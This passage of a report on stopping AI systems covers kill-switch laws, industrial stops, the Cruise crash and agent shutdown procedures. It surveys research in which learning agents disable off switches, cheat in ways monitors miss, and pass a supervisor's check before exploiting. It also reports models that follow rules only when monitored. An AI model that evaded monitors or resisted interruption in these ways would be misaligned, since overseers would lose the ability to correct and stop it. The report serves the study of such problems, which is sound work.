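The figure of seven out of forty slightly exaggerates how rare such duties are. Perez counts thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots separately, and none of them requires a stop. Counting them as one would change the figure to seven out of 28. He also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, so the seven don't include the emergency stop in the Machinery Regulation.

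The United States has no federal law that gives anyone the power to stop a running AI system, but its government has found other ways to stop one. In June 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access by 1 July, after training a new safeguard.

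The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers of the most powerful AI systems to restrict them or shut them down in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. Developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular kind of use, and shut the system down.

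The bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before newly elected members take office in January. Senator John Kennedy had planned a separate bill in September, but Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

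Even if the House bill passes, an order to a model's developer may not stop everything an agent is doing. The program that carries out the model's tool calls often runs on another company's servers. If the developer cuts off the model, that program receives no new instructions, but it can still finish the ones it already has.

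## When is stopping itself dangerous?

Whoever orders a stop has to choose whether to cut the power, bring the machine to rest and then cut the power, or hold it still with the motors on. The wrong choice can hurt people who would have been safe if the machine had kept running.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories.

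| Category | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to its motors at once | A robot arm exceeds its speed limit, and its joints lose power and brake |
| 1 | Uses its motors to come to rest, then cuts their power | A saw's motor slows the blade and then switches off |
| 2 | Uses its motors to come to rest and keeps them powered | A robot arm holds a windscreen in the air while a worker changes its mode |

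A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, because it works without the motors or the program that controls them. But nothing steers the machine while it comes to rest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm can leave its programmed path, whereas it stays on the path in a category 1 stop.

Suppose a saw blade takes 60 seconds to coast to rest without power, but its motor can brake it in 4. A Category 1 stop, which uses the motor to brake before cutting power, is then much safer as long as the motor responds. If the motor's electronics have failed and keep driving the blade, waiting for them prolongs the danger. Cutting power after a time limit solves most of this problem. With a five-second limit, the saw normally stops in 4 seconds, and a failed motor raises the worst case from 60 seconds to only about 65. In ABB's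 IRC5 robot controller, the motors brake the arm and lose power after about one second, according to the manual page *Protective stop and emergency stop*. Operating systems use a similar limit when they signal a program to stop and later kill it if it is still running.

Category 2 gives the weakest protection because the motors stay powered and a fault could start them moving again. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for emergencies and reserves it for changes of operating mode. The designer has to choose a category for each hazard, and Schneider Electric notes that this choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Cutting power to the arm with the windscreen is safe only if the brakes and gripper hold without power.

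### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a process plant, a railway and a distributed software agent as examples. The escalator is the simplest because anyone can see the danger and press the button, but an abrupt halt can throw riders off their feet. For ordinary halts, escalators in Washington used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches. The city's transit authority at first avoided publicising the emergency buttons because it feared pranksters would injure people. It ordered prominent signs after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

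Stopping a process plant can be dangerous if its equipment is shut down in the wrong order. If a reactor mixes two liquids that give off heat as they react, the operators should close the feed valve first and keep the stirrer and cooling pumps running until the mixture has cooled. If they switched everything off at once, the reaction would continue without cooling and could burst the vessel. Plants therefore have automatic systems that shut equipment down in the right order, which makes those systems a target for attackers. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for safe shutdown. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

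On a railway, a stop also requires coordination, because a stationary train endangers the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required the rear guard of a stopped train to walk back along the line for at least three quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. Three quarters of a mile took 15 minutes at three miles an hour. He laid detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of an approaching train to warn its driver. A driver who heard an explosion and then received no other signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal, so the procedure was fail-closed. Crews today can radio the signaller or clip a wire across the rails, which turns the signals behind them to danger.

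If a train carriage fills with smoke in a tunnel, the train should usually continue to the next platform, where passengers are better off than between stations. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Passengers need to know how the alarm works. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoky train pulled the alarm and it worked, but they noticed little or no response and nobody told them it had worked. They could not open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

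A stopped train may also need a running engine to hold it in place, so shutting down the engine can be dangerous. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope in Quebec. Hand brakes and air brakes together held the train, but the air brakes needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people. Canada's transport ministry later prohibited railways from leaving locomotives unattended on main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

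### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses such cars, described the events in its *Order of Suspension* (2023). The taxi braked hard, ran over her and came to a complete stop. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before it stopped again.

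The second movement was part of a routine meant to reduce risk. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling out of traffic and staying put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

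| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel by slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car's first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. A factory's emergency stop would have latched, keeping the machine stopped until someone reset it. Remote staff connected to the car no more than about three seconds after it first stopped, so if it had needed their permission to move again, it would probably have stayed where it was. Koopman recommends that cars wait for such permission after any detected collision. He also argues that a car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it.

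A side camera on Cruise's car showed the trapped woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped dragging her because of a check for wheel slip, without which it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Emergency crews later asked the remote staff to keep the car still until they had freed her.

Waiting can also cause harm. Stranded Cruise taxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. But as in a factory, a needless wait usually does far less harm than a needless start. Engineers call the goal of such a routine a "minimal risk condition". The industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal. The roadside may well have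 been a safer place for the empty car, but the car could not get there safely.

### An agent halted halfway through its work

In Perez's fourth kind of stop, activity also continues elsewhere. An agent's work can be spread over models, tools and servers that belong to different companies, so halting one part may leave the others running.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to move a million customer records from an old database to a new one. The lead agent delegates the work to three sub-agents:

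- The copier copies 10,000 records a minute into the new database.
- The cleaner deletes each batch from the old database 20 minutes after its scheduled copying time, without checking that a copy exists.
- The notifier emails customers a link to a new login page once their records have moved.

After an hour, an operator orders a halt. The copier has moved 600,000 records and the cleaner has deleted 400,000 of the originals.

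| Where the records are | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in the old database | 400,000 |
| In both databases | 200,000 |
| Only in the new database | 400,000 |

Ending the lead agent's program would leave the three sub-agents running. Stopping only the copier would be worse than doing nothing, because 20 minutes later the cleaner would start deleting records that had no copy. Throwing away the new database and going back to the old one would lose 400,000 customers. A safer order is:

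1. **Block the harmful actions.** The operator revokes the cleaner's permission to delete and the notifier's access to email. The database and the mail server enforce this wherever the sub-agents are running. A deletion already in progress may continue, so the operator cancels that too.
2. **Prevent new work.** The operator pauses the lead agent and its list of tasks, so that it can't start replacements for the sub-agents.
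3. **Bring the copier to rest.** The copier finishes its current batch, which takes at most a minute, and then loses its access as well. The website stops accepting changes to customer records until the repair is over.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator saves the logs, the agents' conversations, the pending tasks and a snapshot of both databases. This has to come before the repair, which will overwrite some of the evidence.
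5. **End what remains.** The operator terminates the agents, their background tasks and any timer that could restart them, and then watches both databases to confirm that nothing is still changing them.
6. **Repair the data.** The operator either restores the old database or completes the new one.
7. **Correct what nobody can undo.** The shop can't recall its emails, but it can send a correction and keep the link in them working.

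If the copier itself were damaging records, the operator would stop it first and accept an incomplete batch. The shutdown order depends on which activity does the most harm per minute.

The repair also depends on the reason for the halt. Undoing the migration means copying 400,000 records back to the old database, and finishing it means copying the other 400,000 to the new one. Either takes 40 minutes at the copier's speed. If only the cleaner was at fault, the shop can finish the migration. If the copier was damaging records, the operator can't trust the new database and has to recover the 400,000 deleted originals from a backup.

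### Finding and slowing delegated work

The operator in this example knew there were three sub-agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers large groups of agents that hire one another inside a sandbox economy, a controlled market separated from outside systems. It argues that stopping such a group requires a reliable record of every process an agent has started or delegated. Each agent, and any agent it helps to create, would also carry an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner.

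Gaps in the record grow quickly as agents delegate. If a lead agent delegates to three others, each of those delegates to three more, and each of those to another three, there are 40 agents in all. If the record omits one of the first three and everything below it, an operator who stops every agent on the list will leave 13 running. The proposal also covers only agents inside the sandbox, so it can't guarantee a complete stop once one of them has delegated work outside it.

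Tomašev and colleagues propose letting some automated systems order stops, because people may react too slowly. Their circuit breakers, modelled on those that pause trading in financial markets, would first limit how often certain agents can act and could eventually pause all nonessential activity.

The Singapore Consensus also favours graduated intervention. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as the ability of operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms it cannot tamper with. They divide the work as follows:

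- Developers build the stop outside the agent's reasoning, as a privilege of the surrounding system. They also provide milder measures, from slowing the agent down to isolating it.
- Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to work, decide how serious a problem must be to justify each measure.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary.

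Keeping the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning also protects against a stop from the wrong person, because a separate mechanism can require proof of identity before it acts. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent wrongly judged his instructions to be genuine, so it shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges.

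Measures milder than a full stop are not always safer. Suppose the operator of the database migration slows the copier to 2,000 records a minute and leaves the cleaner alone. The cleaner is 200,000 records behind and gains 8,000 a minute on the copier, so after 25 minutes it starts deleting records that have no copy. The operator has to slow both, or pause the cleaner first.

Bengio and colleagues cite Google Cloud's idea of an "undo stack", which groups an agent's actions into chunks that an operator can each reverse as a unit. In the migration, one chunk might be copying a batch of records and then deleting the originals. The system would have to undo these steps in reverse order, restoring the originals before removing the copies, or it would destroy the only version of each record. They base their principle mainly on companies' designs and government frameworks, not on tests of how well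 stops work. They leave to future work how to retire agents, including how to revoke credentials, end sub-agents and preserve evidence.

### Where to cut off an AI system

An outside authority that wants to stop an agent may have no access to the agent's database permissions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several other levels at which someone could intervene, including the hardware, the network, access to the model, and the harness (the program that carries out the model's tool calls). Whoever has technical control at a given level may not be the company that developed the model.

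Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level allows narrow and broad stops. The table gives examples, with something that could continue after each.

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Copies of the agent elsewhere |
| Network | Block one address | Cut off many addresses | Work that doesn't use those connections |
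| Access to the model | Suspend one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone | Tool calls the harness has already received |
| Harness | End one session | Shut down every copy | Commands that other systems have already accepted |

If the cleaner had scheduled its deletions as jobs inside the database, revoking one database permission would stop them without disrupting anyone else. Withdrawing the model from every user would not, because the database would keep running the jobs.

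Before ordering a stop, according to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials need to know where the incident comes from, which effective measure is least disruptive, who controls that measure, and how to confirm that it has worked. Often they won't know the source in time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to them. The victim can still defend its own systems, but stopping the agents at their source without knowing where they are may require cutting off many more systems.

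A broad shutdown can itself do serious harm, since a data centre that runs a dangerous agent may also host a hospital's records. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez adds that cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

### Before operation resumes

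Aviation has a well-developed procedure for ending a stop. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying corrections that airlines had to make to each aircraft before its next flight. The grounding had no end date, and lifting it depended on evidence that the danger was gone, not on completing the crash investigations. Perez finds no comparable procedure in AI law.

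Cruise faced similar conditions. The DMV suspended its permits on 24 October 2023. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems before the suspension could end. The DMV also objected that Cruise had withheld evidence. At a meeting the day after the accident, the DMV saw a video that ended at the car's first stop, and it learned of the second movement from another government agency.

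Showing that a rare fault is gone can be difficult. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, cars with the updated software would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to give 95 per cent confidence that the update had reduced the rate. Cruise instead searched its past driving data and ran simulations, and concluded that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. The update fixes the known error, but the wait that Koopman recommends would also help when the software misreads a collision in some new way.

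Restarting an agent also causes a problem, because its plan describes conditions as they were before the halt. Suppose the operator of the migration restores the old database, empties the new one and tells the lead agent to carry on. The agent's conversation history still lists record 600,001 as the next to copy, so the agent would leave the first 600,000 out of the new database. The operator should start a new session with an accurate description of both databases, and issue new credentials that cover only the remaining work.

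Tomašev and colleagues call for procedures for resuming safely when a stop proves unwarranted. Even after a false alarm, the operator can't just let everything continue. If the operator had paused all three sub-agents for two hours and repaired nothing, the cleaner's timetable would have kept running. By the end of the pause, all 600,000 records left in the old database would be due for deletion, and 400,000 of them would have no copy. The operator has to change the cleaner so that it checks for a copy before each deletion, and test it on a single batch before letting it handle the rest.

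## Do learning agents learn to avoid interruption?

An agent that learns while operating may also learn from its interruptions. A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, through trial and error. Many algorithms keep a table in which the entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and continues from there. After every step, the algorithm adjusts one entry. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by trying a random one. If interruptions reduce its reward, the agent can learn through these adjustments to avoid places where people stop it, or to disable the stop button.

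*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. The shutdowns lower the average reward for going out, so the robot may learn to stay in and sort, even though its owner cares more about fetching. This can happen even if the robot has no concept of a shutdown. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

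### The interruption operator

Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins with the form of the interruption. Nobody carries the robot inside. Instead, the stop temporarily replaces the robot's policy with another one, so that the robot drives itself inside as if it had chosen to. Their scheme has three parts:

- *I* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. It might be 1 when someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
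- π<sup>INT</sup> is the policy the agent follows during an interruption, such as standing still.
- θ is the probability that the agent obeys when *I* is 1.

The interruption operator (a mathematical operation, not a person) combines these with the agent's own policy π. The agent then takes action *a* with probability

INT<sup>θ</sup>(π)(*a*) = θ*I* · π<sup>INT</sup>(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) · π(*a*)

If someone has pressed the button and θ is 0.9, the robot, whose own policy is to drive forward, stands still with probability 0.9 and drives forward with probability 0.1.

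A stop that works only nine times out of ten still lets the robot explore. If people stopped the robot every time it approached a loading bay, it would never find out what was there and might never learn the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ, the probability that a stop works, start below 1 and rise towards 1 over time.

Their definition compares the agent with the best possible policy. A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of *I* and π<sup>INT</sup>, some sequence of θ that rises to 1 gives

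lim<sub>*t*→∞</sub> (*V*\*<sub>*t*</sub> − *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>*t*</sub>) = 0

*V*\*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward that the best policy could expect from the situation the agent has reached at time *t*, and *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>*t*</sub> is the reward that the agent's own policy could expect from there. Both assume no further interruptions. Past interruptions can affect where the agent ends up, but in the long run they must not make its policy worse, so the gap between the two values must shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

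The agent should therefore behave "just as though it will never experience any further interruptions", in the words of a summary by MIRI, the AI safety institute where Armstrong was a research associate. Behaving this way can reduce the agent's reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent that maximizes its reward given the interruptions does not, in general, meet the definition.

The agent also has to keep trying every action in every state while its share of random actions falls towards zero. Orseau and Armstrong show that it can meet both conditions if the share of random actions is *c*/log *t* and θ is 1 − *c*′/log *t*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants between 0 and 1. With *c*′ = 1, the agent would ignore about 7 per cent of stop commands after a million steps, and would need about 10<sup>43</sup> steps to bring this down to 1 per cent. If the designer chose *c*′ = 0.01 instead,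 the agent would ignore only 0.07 per cent after a million steps, but it would learn much more slowly about places where people always stop it.

Safety engineers would not accept an emergency stop that ignores one press in fourteen, but the schedule is designed for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt the agent at every step. If people let the robot into the loading bay on half its visits, it can explore on those visits, and θ can be 1 from the start, so every interruption takes effect.

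### Q-learning and Sarsa at one square

Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Suppose action *a* in state *s* earned reward *r* and led to state *s*′. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both move *Q*(*s*, *a*) part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

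The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The example below has no discounting, so γ is 1.

A robot at a junction can take a corridor to a square, where it earns 1 for going on and 0 for turning back, or take another route that earns 0.8. An operator forces the robot to turn back on half of its visits to the square. This example ignores the robot's random actions to keep the arithmetic simple.

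Both algorithms learn that going on from the square is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0, but they value the corridor differently. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, so it values the corridor at 1 and keeps choosing it over the other route. Sarsa uses the actions the robot actually took, so its estimate settles at ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and it takes the other route. Sarsa would avoid the square whenever the operator turned the robot back on more than one visit in five.

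The Q-learning robot earns 0.5 per trip on average, although it could earn 0.8 by the other route. Its owner gives up the difference in exchange for a robot that doesn't avoid the operator.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under the conditions on exploration, and that standard Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws *a*′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the executed action. At the square, the robot's own policy is to go on, so Safe Sarsa also values the corridor at 1.

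### Recording the executed action

The result for Q-learning depends on whether the software logs the action the robot intended or the one it executed, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot tries to go on during each of 100 visits to the square, and the operator turns it back 50 times. A log of intended actions would show the robot going on 100 times, while a log of executed actions would show it going on 50 times and turning back 50 times.

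| Action in the log | Average reward for "go on" | Average reward for "turn back" | Q-learning's value for the square | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 1 (50 visits) | 0 (50 visits) | 1 | Through the square |
| Intended | 0.5 (100 visits) | No entries | 0.5 | The other one |

If the log records the agent's intended actions, continuing appears to fail half the time for no reason. Q-learning then avoids the square, as Sarsa does, even though the algorithm, the operator and the rewards have not changed.

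In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind built a small grid in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. On the way, it has to cross a tile that, half the time, holds it in place until the run ends, which takes up to 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a short detour to press a button.

A2C, an algorithm that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Leike and colleagues first had to change their software so that Rainbow learned from the action executed rather than the one it had proposed.

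When a veto acts outside the controller, the controller tends to log the action it commanded instead of what the robot did. If a contactor cuts the power to a robot's motors, the controller may still record "drive forward" and learn that driving forward earns nothing in that spot. The stop mechanism therefore has to report back that the robot stood still. Such a report would not help if a person carried the robot inside, because none of the robot's own actions has that effect. The robot would correctly learn that going outside sometimes ends with it back indoors.

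Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose another way to keep an agent from noticing the reward it loses when interrupted. When someone presses the button, the software switches the agent's inputs to a simulated world in which the agent seems to keep working and earning reward. They point out that turning off learning may not be enough, since an interruption that ends the trial still limits the total reward. Their method requires a simulation realistic enough that the agent learns nothing from the switch.

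### Agents whose actions are modified

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a broader class of interventions. It extends a Markov decision process with a function *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

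An agent can get around such a supervisor in two ways. It can move to states where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor finds nothing to object to. Langlois and Everitt work out which learning algorithms have an incentive to do either:

- Q-learning ignores the modification. It learns the policy that would be best if every chosen action took effect.
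- Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, ignores it too.
- Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed next action as standard Sarsa does, steers away from states where modifications will cost it reward. It doesn't allow for them when choosing its present action.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they can learn to get around the supervisor in both ways.

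Langlois and Everitt tested all four on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses between a real job and a simulated one. In either, it can complete the job honestly or exploit the flaw for one extra point.

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Real job | 2 | 3 |
| Simulated job | 0 | 1 |

If the agent enters the real job, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulated one. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points. The agent gets the job it didn't choose 10 per cent of the time, so an honest agent that picks the real job earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 points on average. The average rewards in the table below follow from the task's rules in the same way. The last two columns give results from the off-switch grid and another grid with a bottle of whisky.

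| Algorithm | Job chosen | Behaviour | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Exploits in the real job, honest in the simulated one | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Each algorithm learned the same policy for the two jobs in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most by passing the supervisor's test and then cheating when the result counted. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their very low scores, because the supervisor keeps catching them and can see that the reward needs fixing.

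The whisky grid shows a drawback of ignoring modifications. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards most of the agent's actions are random and it struggles to reach the goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink because they ignore this damage, just as they ignore interruptions. An agent that doesn't take its off switch into account may therefore also fail to protect itself from damage.

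A designer can avoid the conflict by recording the executed action when an operator intervenes and the intended action when whisky changes what the agent does. Q-learning will then leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky. But the designer has to know in advance which events are interventions and which are damage.

These results also show that the difference between algorithms depends on whether the executed next action enters the update. Leike and colleagues had attributed it to whether the algorithms learn about the policy they are following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy), but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications.

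### Several agents learning together

Even if each agent in a group uses a safely interruptible algorithm, the group can learn to avoid interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam's brake still works, but on a snowy road he is afraid to use it. A stop that no agent can tamper with may still fail if the agents can influence the person who uses it.

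The original definition doesn't carry over to groups because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two conditions. First, the agents must keep trying everything even as θ rises to 1. Second, the probability of each possible update, given the state, the relevant action and the agents' current estimates, must not depend on θ.

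Whether a group meets these conditions depends on what its members can observe. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. They have settled on 0 when an operator starts forcing the second agent to choose 1 half the time. If the first agent records only its own choices, its estimate of the value of 0 will fall from 1 to 0.5, and its records won't show why. If it records both agents' choices, it will learn that (0, 0) earns 1 and (0, 1) earns nothing, which is true however often the operator intervenes.

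El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents meet the definition if they record everyone's actions, explore enough, and don't let interruptions enter their update rule directly. However, the computing resources needed to record everyone's actions grow quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have over a million joint actions in every state.

Agents that record only their own actions can meet the definition if they discard every step in which any agent was interrupted. In the example, the first agent would then value action 0 at 1 again. This requires every agent to receive a signal whenever any agent is interrupted.

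Discarding data can mislead an agent. For example, if the software threw away every step that led into a certain room, the agent would learn to treat the room as unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that discarding is harmless in their model because an interruption changes which actions the agents take but not the results of those actions.

### Agents that plan

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the number of states is finite, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent never stops exploring. A robot that can drive off a cliff breaks the second assumption because it can't get back up.

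Orseau and Armstrong also considered a much more capable agent. It keeps a list of possible models of the world, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience, and occasionally explores at random for a while. They proved that this agent meets the weaker version of their definition in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate. No computer could run the agent itself, but the result shows that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

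The result holds because interruptions change the agent's actions and are not part of the world it models. An agent that does model them can work out at the junction that the corridor is worth 0.5 and choose the other route, even if it has never met the operator. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), an agent that ignores what it knows about how people modify its decisions will generally do worse than it could. Hudson objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the states include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. A coding agent that can read the documentation of its own permission system does not meet this condition, so agents that reason about their off switch need a different analysis.

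### Training language models under a monitor

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make higher-reward outputs more likely. None of the safe-interruptibility proofs covers these methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safe. A2C, which learned to press the button, is a policy-gradient method. At the junction, a simple policy-gradient method would learn to avoid the operator, because whole trips average 0.5 reward on the operator's route and 0.8 on the other.

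*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* tests REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in an appendix. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever actions the agent's policy made least likely. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning's −0.46, while evolution strategies found a policy worth 0.55. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

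Watching whether a language model walks past the button is not enough either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on a text version of the off-switch grid without training them on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect safety score. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had picked the object up. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on other grids.

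There is more evidence about training with monitors that judge a model's answers. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on tasks where it could cheat for reward, and penalised answers that a monitor flagged. In the coding task, the model often learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. Stronger penalties suppressed more of the cheating but increased the risk that the model would learn to evade the monitor.

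Wong and colleagues also tried dropping the flagged answers from training, much as El Mhamdi and colleagues discard interrupted steps. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, this kept the model from altering that activity to escape detection. The model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had never been able to recognise, because those answers stayed in the training data and earned full reward. Dropping answers did not help when the monitor was another language model.

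The experiments penalised or discarded finished answers and did not interrupt an agent at work, so they are indirect evidence about interruption. They suggest that a monitor's accuracy before a model is trained against it is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked at least as well as real ones of similar accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. If a developer trained a coding agent against the classifier that vetoes its commands, the error rate measured before training might no longer apply.

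A model may also learn to behave well only when a monitor is present. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) first trained the model Kimi K2.6 to help as many people as much as possible, to treat rules as means to an end, and to recognise signs of oversight. They then rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful, such as one to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. A monitor was present in every training episode, so a model that always followed the rules earned the same reward as one that followed them only when monitored.

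Before this training, the model followed the rules more often with a monitor than without one, by 1 to 18 percentage points across the three tasks. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change, because a control model without the implanted goals showed no such gap after the same training in two of the tasks. It showed a partial gap in the third, which came from following the policy and not from reasoning about oversight. The effect did not appear in Nvidia's Nemotron models, and it didn't extend to self-preservation on a separate test. Since the reward was the same for both kinds of behaviour, developers could detect the difference only by testing the model when it had reason to believe nobody was monitoring it.

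## When would a goal-directed agent accept being shut down?

An agent that plans ahead can treat its own shutdown as an outcome to seek or avoid. Most goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't make progress on them after it stops. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct or feelings, because an agent's preferring one outcome to another means only that it reliably chooses the first when it could have either.

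### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

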